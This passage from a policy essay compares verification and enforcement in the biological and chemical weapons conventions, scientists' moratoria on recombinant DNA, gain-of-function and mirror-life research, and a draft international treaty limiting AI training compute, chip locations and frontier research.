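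The two governments probably kept quiet because they needed Gorbachev to negotiate German reunification and large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. American senators would have been reluctant to approve new treaties with a government publicly known to be violating an old one. Gorbachev was also under pressure from his own generals, who lied to him, and from republics that wanted independence. Exposing him might have brought to power the hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991.

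Secrecy also meant that Gorbachev risked little by continuing to deny everything. Still, he let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced they had seen an offensive programme, although their hosts insisted the work was defensive.

Kanatjan Alibekov, the second important witness, defected to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and could describe the whole programme, whereas Pasechnik knew his own institute best. Alibek explained that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and that after the accident the work moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton put that plant's estimated capacity at 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials first saw it in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent and invited them.

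### The trilateral inspections

Under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and continued into that year, and promised to abolish it. In May he told an interviewer that he had said to Bush, "We are still deceiving you", because his own experts were hiding work from him. He issued a decree but left the officials who had run the programme in their jobs.

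After more defectors came forward, Britain and the United States concluded that the work was continuing, and in September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement. Russia agreed to open its biological sites, including the defence ministry's, to visits from Britain and the United States, and they accepted visits in return. Western teams toured civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

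The defence ministry's sites were supposed to come next. Russian negotiators spent years disputing the rules for visiting them, and the talks ended in 1996 without a visit. Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. Because access was meant to be reciprocal, the Russians could also justify delay by demanding equal access to Western military and commercial sites.

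Paying institutes to switch to civilian work achieved more than the inspections did. American and European programmes funded the switch at Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, whose staff let foreigners in to confirm it. This worked with institutes that needed the money, but the defence ministry still had a budget, and its three main laboratories remained closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Since 2021 the US government has stated in its compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this, and there is no procedure either country could use to settle the dispute.

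Nobody seriously tried to punish Russia for any of this. In the 1990s it had thousands of nuclear warheads and a Security Council veto, and Western governments wanted its help securing the warheads and wanted to keep Yeltsin's opponents out of power. Meanwhile, UN inspectors were forcing Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, to account for a far smaller biological programme.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

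From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. They agreed on little at first. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the negotiating body, required each state to send an initial declaration to a future organisation within 60 days, but put both the organisation and the number of days in square brackets, which mark wording that not everyone has accepted.

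By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a complete compromise text of about 200 pages, which the United States rejected in July. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of US biodefence laboratories and companies at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Most other governments wanted to continue, but in December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

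Companies had reason to worry about inspections, because a drug firm's most valuable secrets may be a strain of microbe and the conditions for growing it, and an inspector would want to examine both. But if the firm is allowed to cover up equipment and withhold samples, a weapons laboratory can do the same and give the same reason.

The American doubts about catching cheats were reasonable too. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but microbes multiply. A culture that doubles every half hour grows more than a thousandfold in five hours, so a state can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards. It doesn't need a large site either. In a secret test around 2000, Pentagon staff spent about $1.6 million building a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and used it to make harmless bacteria.

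The *New York Times* revealed that test in September 2001, together with a CIA project to copy a Soviet germ bomb and a plan to make a more dangerous kind of anthrax. The US government said all of this was defensive and therefore legal. That may have been true, but the Soviet Union had said the same about Biopreparat, and the United States had not told the other parties about the work. The protocol would have required the United States to declare at least some of its biodefence programmes.

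A month later, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, who killed himself before he could be tried. A National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the anthrax's origin. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a lawful laboratory that would have passed any inspection of its purpose.

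### Chemical weapons: inspectors, and a rule nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also defines chemical weapons by their purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
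|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared military and industrial sites |
| If a party suspects another | Complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection of any site |
| Who can block it | Any permanent member | Three-quarters of a 41-member council |

Inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a process that ended in 2023. The chemical industry had accepted inspections and helped design them. Inspections were easier to design for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because a militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs many tonnes and requires particular ingredients that inspectors can track.

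Challenge inspections were meant for undeclared weapons. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. It must let the inspectors into the suspect area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, although it may shroud equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive.

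No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the inspectors might find nothing because the accused state had used those 108 hours to clean up. The government could also expect a challenge to one of its own sites in return. After so many years without a request, even a justified one would look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes each government more reluctant to be first.

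Members have found other ways to investigate. After Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again, they set up an OPCW team to identify who was responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. They have been more cautious with Russia. In November 2026 Britain told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* cites the nerve agent attack in England in 2018, the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies the charges. Britain asked other members to support an OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine, but did not ask for a challenge inspection. The convention has a far better inspection system than the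 biological weapons ban, but its members still have not solved the problem of a violator that is too powerful to punish.

### The talks in Geneva

Members of the biological convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The United States had proposed such a group the year before, two decades after it rejected the protocol. BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven subjects, which also include scientific developments and help for countries under attack.

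CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026. But every agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole text is agreed, and the group works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely on the convention. Other disputes do not follow the usual alliances. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes an argument over exports, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon.

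The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, expects a deal but has warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks but not of secret programmes.

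Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons did not become widespread in the half-century after 1975, though many people had feared they would, and he gives the convention much of the credit. It probably deserves some, because few governments want to admit to a weapon that nearly everyone has renounced, and the Soviet Union had to hide its programme even from most of its own officials. But the military drawbacks that led the United States to give up germ weapons in 1969 applied to other countries too, and would have discouraged many of them even without a treaty.

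Under the draft, a deal in December would create two new bodies, one to review science and one to organise cooperation and assistance, but no inspectors. Another working group would discuss verification. In August, according to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator proposed that this group cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. These are roughly the questions that Article I left open in 1972. The review conference in 2027 would have to approve the plan, and Russia would have to agree at every step.

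## Moratoria on dangerous biology: from recombinant DNA to mirror life

The Soviet government hid its germ weapons programme and denied it existed. Universities and companies have also done biology that frightened people, but mostly in the open, and the scientists involved often raised the alarm themselves. The scientists then paused the work, or a city council or funding agency stopped it. The halts that have ended lasted between seven months and just over three years.

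### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect the people handling it. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York raised this danger with Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist working with such genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the genes into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

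By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off the experiments the group thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

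Time compared the letter to the physicists' 1939 appeal to stop publishing on fission, which Joliot's group in Paris rejected. Berg's group asked for more, a halt to the experiments themselves, and it succeeded. The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but no violation has come to light. Complying was fairly easy, since few laboratories could do the experiments yet and the letter did not restrict most other research.

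In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to let most of the work resume under strict rules, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The moratorium ended after seven months because they had agreed on these precautions to replace it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, turned this idea into guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security. P1 required only ordinary good practice, P3 required negative air pressure, and P4 required airlocks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for the vast majority of such research in the United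 States and could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over companies.

### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard University planned to refit a laboratory for genetic research at a higher security level. Some of its biologists objected, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings that summer. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*). The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, while less risky work continued.

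The council also wanted a citizens' panel to review the research. The Cambridge City Manager (1976), who chose its members, decided against mixing supporters and opponents because he expected them to fight each other. He instead appointed residents. Several worked in public health, but none did scientific research. A local businessman, Daniel Hayes, became chairman.

The panel heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. It decided unanimously that the research could safely go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's (*Testing 'God's Law'*, The Harvard Crimson). In January 1977 Mayor Vellucci asked the council to extend the moratorium by 90 days, and it agreed to 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). In February the council rejected his amendment to ban the research completely (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). It then voted unanimously to make the panel's recommendations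 law, with Vellucci in favour.

The Cambridge City Council's ordinance required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city committee and train all laboratory staff. It applied to anyone who proposed to use the technology in Cambridge, including companies that NIH could not regulate. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but this ordinance did.

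The panel's members had no scientific training and may have been unlikely to overrule the experts who briefed them, but they heard scientists on both sides, including George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research. The members also had no grants or careers at stake, so their approval probably reassured the public more than another scientific committee's would have.

NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were small, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. Recombinant bacteria have not caused the epidemics people feared. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

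### Altered bird flu viruses

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups wanted to find out whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the research itself could lead to one, by accident or on purpose.

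Both groups had submitted articles to journals, and in December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity urged the journals to leave out the methods. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, backing Kawaoka's revised article unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The Dutch government used export controls, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in 2026, to make Fouchier obtain a licence before he published. Both articles had appeared in full by the end of June.

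On 20 January 2012, during this dispute, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to a year while governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed safety, then ended it in January 2013 because they thought they had allowed enough time. Researchers who depended on US funding had to wait a few weeks longer for new American rules. Nobody enforced the pause, and the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it ended. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this research, complains that neither Fouchier nor Kawaoka had compared its risks and benefits before publishing (Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*).

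The government imposed the next halt. In the summer of 2014 a federal laboratory exposed dozens of its own staff to anthrax that might have been live, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. In October the White House stopped funding gain-of-function research on flu and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, meaning work that could make those viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH soon exempted ten of them. The government only asked privately funded researchers to join in. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, and in 2019 it cleared Kawaoka and Fouchier to resume their work.

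Officials had to judge which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not cover a bat coronavirus project based partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, provided the researchers stopped work and reported the result if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. NIH later accused the group running the grant of failing to report such a result promptly, which the group denied. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and NIH considers the viruses in that project too different to have caused the pandemic. But the affair convinced many American politicians that they could not trust scientists and their funders to apply the rules themselves.

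In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The United States Government (2026) followed it in July with a policy that permanently bans such funding. The ban covers work with any biological agent, not just those on a list, if the work is likely enough to make the agent more harmful in specified ways and could seriously damage society. An independent board must review a project if researchers aren't sure whether the ban covers it. Scientists who discover that it covers work they have done must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the board may audit a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless.

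The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by the middle of January 2027. The rules still don't cover institutions without federal funding, although a working group is considering how to include them. The ban applies to American money spent abroad, but not to research that other countries pay for. In October, China proposed banning the export of some gain-of-function technology, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). That ban would not stop anyone from doing the research in China.

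The American Society for Microbiology argued that the categories are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). In *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*, one of its officials told CIDRAP that the country should instead pay for safer laboratories and better training. Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) because it would rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The board could block useful vaccine research if it treats doubtful cases strictly, but if it is lenient, the ban could turn out much like the 2017 review procedure.

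### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Efforts to stop scientists from making cloned or genetically edited children have relied mainly on national law and professional disapproval. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies, but the talks broke down because the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, calling on states to prohibit all human cloning. Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning kept it legal. Nobody is known to have cloned a child. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He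 Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans or suspected them, but none made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made such procedures a specific crime. His case led 18 scientists to call for a global moratorium in 2019, but governments have not agreed to one.

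### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could be useful as drugs. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built entirely from such molecules, and nobody has made one.

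On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes the 299-page technical report behind the warning. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium, with its molecules reversed, might infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It would struggle to find usable food, but the scientists thought a sturdy one might still thrive.

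Several of the signatories had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds while working on the report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the technology was at least ten years away. Mirror life is unusual among suspected dangers because the people best able to build it gave it up before anyone could. This also means they can't test how dangerous mirror organisms would be without creating them.

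Other organisations soon backed them. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and further meetings followed in Manchester and Singapore. The Debrief reported a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work (ECOticias). In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before anyone could create mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 added a financial penalty by classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

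Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have long argued for allowing gain-of-function research under safeguards, concluded in 2026 that mirror organisms should not be made. They asked whether the work would protect humanity from a serious threat, whether qualified people had weighed its risks and benefits, and whether anyone could reduce those risks. Wain-Hobson agrees with them about mirror life but thinks experiments like Fouchier's fail the same test.

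People disagree more about where to draw the line. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging technologies, argued for a few narrow prohibitions rather than a sweeping global framework (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). A ban on living mirror cells alone would still allow drug research. But researchers have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and the UN board warned that further progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and possible for more people to make (BBC Science Focus). Rules that cover only the final step may therefore allow research that leaves little work to do before someone can make a living mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by government regulation.

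### Do halts need small profits and a close-knit field?

The recombinant DNA moratorium held even though people could see that the field might be valuable, probably because seven months was a short wait. In November 1974, just over three months into the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, which two signatories of Berg's letter had invented. The patents eventually earned the two universities involved about $255 million. A plausible explanation for such halts is that scientists will only give up work when there is little money in it and they all know one another, but the part about money fits this case badly.

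Competition strained the later rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved, then destroyed the results. Strict local law did not drive companies away. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the Cambridge council had revived its citizens' panel in 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Cambridge Day credits the ordinance with leading to the boom. That may overstate its effect, since Harvard and MIT were already there, but companies knew which rules they had to follow.

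The voluntary pause in flu research lasted only a year, even though the field was close-knit and the profits were small. Scientists' careers and reputations depended on the work, and because they knew and trusted one another, they were less inclined to stop a colleague from resuming it. He Jiankui also seems to have wanted fame more than money. Friendly relations among scientists did not lead to his exposure in time, and may have helped keep his secret.

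Small profits do matter, but mainly because they leave researchers dependent on a few funders. NIH could stop most American work on altered viruses by withholding money, whereas OpenAI paid for its own training and decided for itself how long its pauses in 2026 would last. The number of people able to do the work matters too. Suppose that each laboratory that could break a moratorium has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 39 laboratories, the chance of at least one violation that year is

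1 − 0.99^39 ≈ 32%

With 400 laboratories it is 98%. In hindsight, a single violation of the 1974 moratorium would probably have harmed nobody, but if the scientists are right about mirror bacteria, a single violation of a ban on making them would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

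## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how it would be enforced

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone want a halt to its development that binds even companies and governments that would rather continue. Biologists were able to halt recombinant DNA research in 1974 by agreeing among themselves, because few laboratories could do the work. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for a binding halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that no government is ready to sign it and say their numbers are best guesses.

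Under Article I, states would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft also counts any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accused state therefore couldn't defend itself by claiming a peaceful purpose, as the Soviet Union did with its germ laboratories.

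### Limits on training and chips

The main limits apply to computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this case and notes that the computing used to train frontier AI had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The draft treaty sets these rules for a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it is illegal.
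- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, it needs no permission.
- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

Many developers have already trained models with more compute than the ban would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Companies could keep running these models but could not improve them much. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

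To enforce these limits, states would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. An H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second if it uses a fast, low-precision number format and runs at half its peak speed. A training run then takes

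time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

Sixteen chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. With 10,000 chips, a developer reaches 10^24 in about 28 hours.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
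| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The drafters' target dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to break the ban, except that the largest could break it on the first day. The text of Article V is stricter and gives states 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into declared sites. That deadline looks optimistic, since the drafters' target dates allow two years for the smallest clusters.

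Someone could also cheat by linking many small clusters. If 1,000 groups of 16 chips worked together perfectly, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they share a fast connection or work on the same job. It also restricts research into training models across scattered sites.

### Inspectors and vetoes

Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the monitored sites. They would install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so inspectors could also slow the connections between chips until large training runs became impractical. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

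*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special monitoring hardware. Security features inside the chips could eventually replace some inspectors, but the drafters expect developing them to take another two to five years. A government that signed today would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or turn off the chips.

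An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The two leading AI powers would probably not sign on other terms, but the consensus rule would also let either one block a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site.

Any party could request such an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But China and the United States could each veto an inspection of itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. The inspected state would also have to approve the individual inspectors.

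The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting Washington and Beijing investigate each other independently. Both would receive everything the technical staff learned and keep using satellites and spies. All parties would have to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and treat their non-disclosure agreements as void. A government that blocked an inspection would also look guilty. Still, formal inspections would work best against smaller states, which have no veto and are the least able to build superintelligence.

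### How many chips a state could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* draws on a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and another 1.1 million to unidentified owners in China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Further tracing might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers alone have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

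An undisguised site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be fairly easy to spot from above. It would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips would have cooling equipment that looked like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

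*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. The study covers concealment only briefly, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Satellite images are also useful for monitoring known data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found discrepancies between company announcements and images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, so inspectors shouldn't rely on owners' declarations.

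The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed to the project's plan, so he is not an independent judge of it.

Finding 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips would still leave about 300,000 missing. If each matched an H100, they could reach the treaty's limit in under an hour. In a year they could perform nearly 10^28 operations, about 10,000 times the limit. They would draw about 390 MW, so their owner would probably have to spread them over dozens of sites and find a way to train a model across all of those sites.

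A capable state could still cheat, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can keep its secret project far smaller than today's frontier projects. That may be enough to prevent superintelligence if building it requires enormous computing power. However, everyone else would have stopped under this treaty, so even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

### Better algorithms and the research ban

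Developers have been finding ways to reach a given level of ability with about a third as much computing each year. If that continued, the computing needed would fall a hundredfold in

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

If better algorithms cut the computing needed a hundredfold, a run just below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

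Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The treaty's staff would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. That line would be hard to draw, because a faster way to train a medical model may also work for a chatbot.

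The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates freedom of speech. There were also few nuclear weapons designers, whereas millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

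Enforcement would focus on a much smaller group, the technical staff of the leading AI companies. The drafters put their number at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 such methods and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks. Tracking 5,000 people may be harder than it sounds, since the Soviet Union hid the scale of a germ weapons programme at least five times that size until a scientist defected.

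As the drafters argue, a limit on computing becomes less effective if algorithms keep improving, so the treaty's long-term success would depend on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the rules on chips and easier to abuse.

One of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. The draft regulates training much more strictly than the use of existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could speed up AI research much. By November 2026 Dario Amodei wanted companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If existing models can do banned research, inspectors would have to check what the models in every large data centre are working on. The drafters warn that this would require more invasive monitoring and might become impossible as AI advances.

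### Force and withdrawal

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state or group, whether or not it has joined the treaty, when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, the party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

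Under the treaty, unlike under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would know in advance which activities could get them attacked. But the Council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed. A state outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right covers a state that has suffered an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. They call such strikes pre-emptive, although most would be preventive.

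The drafters cite Stuxnet and the 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents, but point out that a precedent doesn't prove a measure works. Neither Stuxnet nor the strikes settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

A party could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to destroy or give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other states could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. In practice, a country that left would lose its AI industry. A great power, however, could refuse to give up its chips. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop.

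The other states might then have months to respond, or much less. With 100,000 H100s, a state could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, but 10^27 would take about 116 days. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would require. Destroying all the world's AI chips and chip factories could extend the warning to a decade or more, but the drafters want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They also mention switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips, though this would give each government control over part of its main rival's economy.

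### If the United States refuses

The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. The drafters expect most other governments to join because only treaty members could buy AI chips or the machines to make them. This is plausible, since a few companies supply the whole world.

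An American refusal is much harder to overcome. The United States has the leading projects and would give up the most. The other parties could impose sanctions on it, but they depend on its technology and military protection, and an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war. In September 2026 President Trump rejected international control of AI, and his government's talks with China have not covered limits on development.

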